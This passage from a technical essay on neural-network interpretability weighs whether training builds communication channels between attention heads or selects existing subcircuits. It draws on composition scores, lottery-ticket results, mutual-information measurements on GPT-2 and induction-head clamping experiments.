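The composition score indicates a channel from the writer to P but not to Q, and the projection kernel indicates the opposite. They disagree because P reads the writer's strongest direction, while Q can read every direction the writer uses but is most sensitive to those where the signal is weak.

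Neither ranking is right in general, because the weights don't determine how much information each direction carries. The inhibition signal in *Talking Heads* is a reason to ignore strength, since it doesn't use the heads' strongest directions. But the projection kernel can also easily miss a signal that uses only one of a head's 64 directions.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares the composition score with experiments on two-layer networks as they run. The score picked out the most important connections, but its other results were much harder to interpret than those from ablation.

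Some methods look for heads that are active in similar ways instead of comparing weights. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) adapts a procedure from brain imaging, measuring the similarity between every pair of heads and keeping a fixed share of the strongest links. With a share of 5%, GPT-2 small would have 515 links, trained or untrained. Fixing the share makes it easier to compare the shape of the graph between models, but it can't show how many channels there are. Wang lets the number vary, but that number depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

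Heads can also be active together without helping the model. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) gives the example of heads that all add a similar bias, which the rest of the network then cancels. Removing such a group might even improve the model. The study therefore ablates each proposed group and compares the damage with that from ablating random groups. In the ordinary dense models it tested, ablating the proposed groups did more damage. Attention patterns were a less reliable guide to which heads mattered. In two models, heads that attend to the start of the text became important about 2 billion training tokens before they developed that attention pattern. At one checkpoint, some previous-token heads had a sharp pattern but no detectable effect.

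Passing an ablation test doesn't show that another method would find the same groups. Wang's communities, which come from weights alone, each span at least eight of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. An easy way to test whether another method finds the same groups would be to group the model's heads by activity and compare the members. If the groups differed, both methods could still be right, since the we-based method measures potential channels and the activity-based method measures correlated activity.

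The result also depends on what counts as ordinary behaviour. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) models each head's average behaviour and measures how far the head departs from it. In GPT-2, four of the six most predictable heads are also among the eight that contribute most to the average prediction. These four heads would rank near the top by contribution but near the bottom by unusual behaviour.

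### Whether the channel is the stable unit

Someone who prefers channels can accept everything above about subcircuits and reply that many of them may produce the same message in the same directions, as component A and its replacement did in the toy network. If real networks are like this, the different diagrams vary mostly in how the message is produced and have the channel in common. *Beyond Patching* (2026) proposes a search method based on a similar idea. It looks for a small set of directions shared by many components, and aims for results that stay the same across different wordings of a task.

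The most relevant evidence comes from Makou and colleagues, who copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one frequency band into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt it was copied from at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The messages are therefore interchangeable across bands, even though ACDC finds different subcircuits for different bands.

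But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which in most of the models was the last layer or close to it. Every successful subcircuit has to end by producing the answer in a form that the fixed output matrix can decode, so agreement near the end of the network is unavoidable and is little evidence about channels in the middle. The swaps also used the full model, so they don't show that one subcircuit could use another's signal.

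Makou and colleagues also ran the subcircuits themselves and found that the residual stream kept nearly the same geometry as in the full model, with a median similarity of at least 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure ignores rotations, so two subcircuits could write the same information in different directions and still score 1. A component with fixed weights might be able to read it from only one of them.

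The weights provide some evidence for a particular shared channel. In the models above 70 million parameters, all or most of the heads that attend like induction heads had edges in the common core. These heads also had higher composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers. This suggests the previous-token signal is a stable part of copying, whichever other edges a search selects.

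Other results suggest that channels can vary as much as subcircuits. Braun and colleagues found that the heads that attend to the previous token in their four-layer model mostly write to different subspaces. Heads with the same behaviour therefore need not share a channel, although these heads may be passing on different information about the previous token. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues enumerated, a single algorithm matched several subspaces, which is clearer evidence that channels can vary.

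A direct test would start with several subcircuits for one task that share few edges, such as those from Chen and colleagues. Researchers would pick a component in the middle of the network that several of these subcircuits include, for example a name mover, and run each subcircuit alone. They would record the signal that reaches the name mover's queries along the directions it reads, then transfer that signal from one subcircuit to another. If the name mover attended to the name that the transferred signal indicated, the two subcircuits would share a channel despite their different edges. Signals from subcircuits for an unrelated task would serve as a control.

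The test might also fail because the subcircuits have no reader in common. The three-edge chain for IOI has no edge into any head's queries, so it has nothing to exchange with a subcircuit that works by steering a name mover's attention. If most alternative subcircuits differ in this way, they share no channel before the output, and the channel would be no more stable than the subcircuit.

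## Does training select subcircuits or build channels?

The 2023 LessWrong thread contains two accounts of what training does to a network's random initial weights. In one, training builds channels in a network that starts with almost none. In the other, training mostly uncovers a good subcircuit that was there from the start.

Wentworth introduces his account by comparing a 19th-century family of 12 in a 500-square-foot home with a few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana. In the home, everybody knows what everybody else is doing and privacy is hard to get, so channels are abundant and modules are scarce. Isolation takes the trappers no effort, but getting a message to anyone is slow and difficult. Wentworth hypothesizes that neural networks and brains start out like the trappers, throwing away nearly all information by default. He calls this a mental model and an intuitive story,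 and says he isn't trying to defend it in the post.

If the hypothesis is right, the amount of optimisation needed to build a channel should grow roughly with the number of parts along it, because training has to adjust each part to pass on the right message. Channels should also carry little beyond what training rewards. For example, a channel between the parts of a network that handle two distant pixels should carry only what those pixels have in common in the training images, and the network gains nothing from connecting those parts if the pixels are unrelated. Wentworth allows for one large exception. Two channels might be coupled so that strengthening a useful one also strengthens a useless one.

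Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, objected that a transformer can route any two inputs together by changing just two parameters. The objection is serious because the residual stream lets a head in layer 1 write directly to a head in layer 11. The layers in between can interfere with the message, but they don't have to relay it. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, 6.4% of head pairs one layer apart have a selected connection, compared with 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. If each extra layer made a connection harder to form, we would expect the rate to fall with distance. But Wang selects connections that stand out from others at the same distance, so comparing rates across distances gives only weak evidence.

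### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, started from a puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. Researchers could often remove over 90% of the weights without losing accuracy, but when they trained the resulting small network from scratch, it did worse. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more training steps, provided it keeps its original starting weights. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one:

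1. Initialise a network at random and save its starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example the smallest 20% in each layer. Record the survivors in a mask $m$, which has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, giving $m\odot\theta_0$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Train again from there and repeat.

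Their smallest network has 266,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits. After seven rounds of pruning, about 21% of the weights remained, and this ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. The advantage disappeared when only 3.6% of the weights remained.

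Both the starting weights and the choice of connections matter. When Frankle and Carbin kept the 21% mask but drew new random weights, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and ended up half a percentage point less accurate. Randomly chosen subnetworks also learned more slowly and less well as they got sparser.

In the thread, MadHatter gave a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the network starts with something very close to a correct model of its environment and training mostly removes everything else. But Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights do, so the tickets are far from finished at the start. They conjecture that ordinary training finds a well-initialised subnetwork and trains it, but they say they haven't tested this. Their procedure can't test it, because it needs a fully trained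 network to choose the mask.

The original result also doesn't carry over directly to larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet dataset. The pruned network was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and only 0.3 points more accurate than a network with the same mask and new random weights. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values, worked better.

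To find out how early, they trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with the data in different random orders, and blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If no blend had a noticeably higher error, they called the network stable, because the order of the data no longer affected which region of solutions it ended up in. A small ResNet became stable after 3% of training, but ResNet-50 took 20%. Sparse pruned subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. So in larger networks, this method can find a winning ticket only after some training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists scalability and the lack of an agreed experimental setting as open issues.

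### Subnetworks that work without training

The sculptor comparison better fits a stronger result in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), which reports subnetworks that perform well even though their weights never change. One, inside a random Wide ResNet-50, is smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but matches its performance on ImageNet. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection a few fixed random values and lets an algorithm choose among them. A small digit classifier reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

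Something similar works for transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, reused a single random layer with a different mask each time. Their subnetworks reached 98% and 92% of the performance of trained transformers on two translation benchmarks. Both results used pretrained token embeddings, so they depended partly on training.

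However, choosing a mask is a kind of training. A network with 266,000 weights has $2^{266{,}000}$ possible masks, so the choice can hold up to 266,000 bits of information about the task. With eight possible values per connection, the limit is about 800,000 bits. The good subnetwork is there from the start, but only as one of an enormous number of options, and finding it takes a lot of optimisation.

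The choice of mask can also create a channel. Suppose that in a stream of width 3, component A writes $(1,-1,0)$ when some fact holds and nothing otherwise. Component B has the random reading weights $(0.6,\,0.6,\,0.5)$, so it receives

$$0.6\times 1+0.6\times(-1)+0.5\times 0=0$$

whether or not the fact holds. The composition score is zero, so there is no potential channel from A to B. Now delete B's second weight. B receives 0.6 when the fact holds, and the score rises to 0.54. Every weight in the pruned network was there at initialisation, but the channel wasn't. Training by deletion would have selected a subcircuit and built a channel in the same step.

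Both hypotheses can be true in this way if the tickets are subcircuits and not channels, as Wentworth held. The two are even easier to reconcile for the original, trainable tickets, because a subnetwork can be a good starting point for training without yet passing on any useful message. MadHatter answered that the lottery ticket hypothesis at least rules out a scarcity of useful subcircuits at initialisation. It does show that they exist, but they can still be a tiny fraction of all subnetworks, as the poor results from random pruning suggest.

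### Whether an untrained network loses information

Erik Jenner was the first in the thread to object to the claim that random networks lose information, and he used an invertible network as his example. He thought a real network would lose information mainly where its layers are narrower than its input, which depends on the architecture, not on random weights. Wentworth suggested that mutual information might still work as a measure if one treats the weights as unknown.

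A single bit is enough to see what this changes. Let a component output $M$ XOR $W$, where $M$ is the message and $W$ is a random bit fixed at initialisation, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then

$$I(M;\,M\oplus W\mid W)=1\text{ bit},\qquad I(M;\,M\oplus W)=0\text{ bits}$$

An observer needs to know $W$ to undo the scrambling, and learns nothing without it. A later component in an untrained network is in much the same position as an observer who doesn't know $W$, because its random weights are independent of $W$. Training can adapt the later component to the earlier one. This seems to be the best way to make the scarce-channels hypothesis precise, but Wentworth conceded that the quantity may not be practical to compute.

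For mutual information with known weights, a later theorem extends Jenner's point to real transformers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never give the same final state at the last token. "Injective" means that no two inputs share an output. For prompts $s$ and $s'$ and weights $\theta$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final state and consider the squared distance

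$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

With the usual smooth activation functions, $h$ is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof constructs one setting of the weights at which the two states differ, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of producing a collision. A gradient descent step can't map a set of weights that has volume into one that has none, so the probability remains zero throughout training.

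Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. They recovered prompts exactly from the states at one layer of GPT-2 small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, but their algorithm needs the state at every position. Although the theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole prompt, they leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

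So an untrained transformer doesn't literally throw out nearly all information about its input. But this doesn't help explain what training does, because the last state determines the prompt both before and after training. The theorem also treats states as distinct however small the difference between them. A prompt of 1,024 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about 16,000 bits to specify, while 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each hold only 12,288, so at that precision some prompts must produce the same state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if one restricts the possible inputs, since many of their components are not injective on their own.

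### Measurements on an untrained GPT-2

MadHatter tried to settle the matter by measuring mutual information between two models given the same text. One was an untrained model the size of GPT-2 small, and the other was GPT-2 itself, as a stand-in for knowledge of the environment. MadHatter approximated both residual streams, $X$ and $Y$, by normal distributions, for which

$$I(X;Y)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_X\,\det\Sigma_Y}{\det\Sigma_{XY}}$$

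where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the two streams and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is that of both together. The result was about 142 at the start of the first layer and fell to about 98 after the last. These numbers looked high to MadHatter, who suspected an error from estimating the covariances with too little data. The estimate fell as the number of data points grew, although it seemed to level off above zero.

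The suspicion was reasonable, because with 768 dimensions on each side, even two independent streams would give an estimate of around 30 nats from 10,000 samples. The highest value also comes before the first layer, when each stream contains only the current token and its position. Both models receive the same token, so their streams should share information even if no component passes messages. The values before and after each attention block are also identical to every printed digit. Attention should change the stream, so this may be a mistake.

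Wentworth was more interested in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the stream varies along each of its main directions. He argued that if a few eigenvalues dominate, there are only a few channels, which affect nearly everything, whereas abundant channels would produce many medium-sized eigenvalues. MadHatter found a few large eigenvalues but still held that every channel was open.

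The number of channels here depends on how much noise there is. Suppose a stream of width 3 has variances of 100, 1 and 1 along its axes, and each axis carries a separate, normally distributed message. With noise of variance $N$, an axis with variance $S$ carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S/N)$ bits. If $N$ is 1, the first axis carries 3.3 bits and the others carry half a bit each, so Wentworth's description is about right. If $N$ is 0.01, the first carries 6.6 bits and the others 3.3 each, and it would be strange to say there is only one channel. A network adds no random noise when it runs, apart from rounding. For a component, noise is mostly the other messages it can't separate from the one it needs, and the eigenvalues don't measure that.

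MadHatter also computed the Jacobian, a matrix that measures how much a small change to each number in an earlier state changes each number in a later state. MadHatter had predicted that it would have essentially full rank, meaning that changes in different directions would have distinct effects downstream. Wentworth expected it to give much the same answer as the covariance matrix. Neither prediction was quite right, because many of the Jacobian's singular values were close to zero but many others were not much smaller than the largest. MadHatter computed it only for one token's effect on itself and for two tokens two positions apart, and said that a proper answer would require many more.

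### Coupling over the course of training

Wang measured potential channels throughout training, using public checkpoints of the Pythia models. The table gives the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage at least two below.

| Model and training step | Key route | Query route | Value route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, step 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
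| Step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Step 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia 2.8B, step 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Step 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| Step 143,000 (final) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

In both models, most pairs on the key and query routes score above chance after 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. Scores below chance, which Wang calls avoidance, mostly appear later. The larger model has no starting row because the public files labelled step 0 contain the final weights.

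Chance level is above zero, so the first row doesn't confirm that networks start with hardly any channels. In a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, a head that reads 64 random directions out of 768 picks up on average one twelfth of the squared length of anything an earlier head writes. The overlap between two random 64-dimensional subspaces is also invertible with probability one, so none of the earlier head's messages is completely blocked. A closed channel would score exactly zero, which Wang calculates would be 36 standard deviations below chance for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small. An untrained network therefore has practically no closed channels between its heads, much as MadHatter claimed.

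These channels may still be almost useless. Suppose 100 earlier heads each write an independent random vector of the same length. Each head's message makes up 1% of the variance that a later head receives. If the later head treats the other messages as noise, it receives only about half a bit from each message across its 64 dimensions. Untrained attention also weights all earlier positions almost equally, as MadHatter pointed out, so near the end of a 1,024-token prompt each token gets about a thousandth of the weight. One can describe this as many open channels or as very little communication, and scores at chance level fit both descriptions.

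The later rows are more informative because they show that training strengthens most of the potential channels on the key and query routes very early. If training instead built channels one at a time, with great difficulty, we might expect a few pairs' scores to rise far above chance while the rest didn't change. Perhaps the heads first learn to use the same few directions in the stream, which would raise the scores of most pairs at once. Wang doesn't report how the stricter comparison, which picks out exceptional pairs, changes during training, so it's unclear when dedicated connections appear.

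Avoidance fits poorly with the comparison to fur trappers, who are isolated without any effort. If avoidance limits crosstalk, as seems likely, then training has to build some of the network's isolation as well as its channels.

### Growing an induction head with parts already in place

Measurements at checkpoints show the order in which components appear, but not which ones depend on others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tests for these dependencies by intervening during training. The researchers trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model has to give the matching label. The labels are random in each sequence, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt.

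At first, the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gives 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. To find out what caused the delay, the researchers used clamping. From the first step of training, they set some of the network's internal values to what a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the remaining parts.

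A simplified version of their toy model explains why this helps. Suppose three parts $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single numbers, and the task is to make their product equal 1. The loss and the strength of the training signal for $a$ are

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|=|(1-abc)\,bc|$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the signal for $a$ is about 0.01. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, the signal becomes 0.9, which is about 90 times stronger. No part learns quickly until the others have begun to work, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls quickly.

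The researchers clamped different parts of the induction circuit and compared the loss curves. Giving the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference to the shape of the curve. Clamping the first layer's whole contribution shortened the drop from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When they clamped everything needed to find the right image, the network learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau. When they clamped the copying instead, a short plateau and a sudden drop remained. They concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together:

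- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head reads its queries and keys from the right subspaces and matches them.
- The induction head reads its values from the right subspace and copies the label to the output.

The second and third of these subcircuits each include a routing step, in which the head learns where in the stream to read. Under the definitions used here, that step forms a channel. The results support a version of Wentworth's claim that channels are hard to train, since a channel improves performance little until the components at both ends work. But the difficulty arises because the parts depend on one another, which can happen even when the writer and reader are in adjacent layers. The researchers never clamped the routing steps separately from the matching and copying, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the delay was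 due to the channels.

Learning time also depended on the task. Matching took longer to learn when there were more classes of image, though copying did not, while copying took much longer when there were more possible labels, though matching did not. With more labels, more information has to reach the output, so the second result fits the idea that channels take longer to learn when they carry more. Alternatively, the routing may have been easy, and the model may have needed the extra time to learn an accurate output for each label.

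The same study also bears directly on lottery tickets. The researchers trained the network eight times from the same random weights, each time with only one of the second layer's eight heads switched on. Every head learned to solve the task alone, but some took longer than others. The fastest was also the first to emerge and the strongest when all eight trained together, which suggests that its initial weights gave it an advantage. The other heads didn't keep the same order. The one that came second in the full network was one of the slower ones on its own, perhaps because the first head's progress helped it when they trained together.

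So the random weights seem to influence which head contributes most, but training still has to build the matching, the copying and the connections. The full network also built more connections than it needed. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads in an overlapping pattern, and removing any single induction head lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's expectation that a network will pass around as little information as it can. The extra heads may have formed because they speed up learning, since the networks restricted to one head took longer to reach nearly the same final performance.
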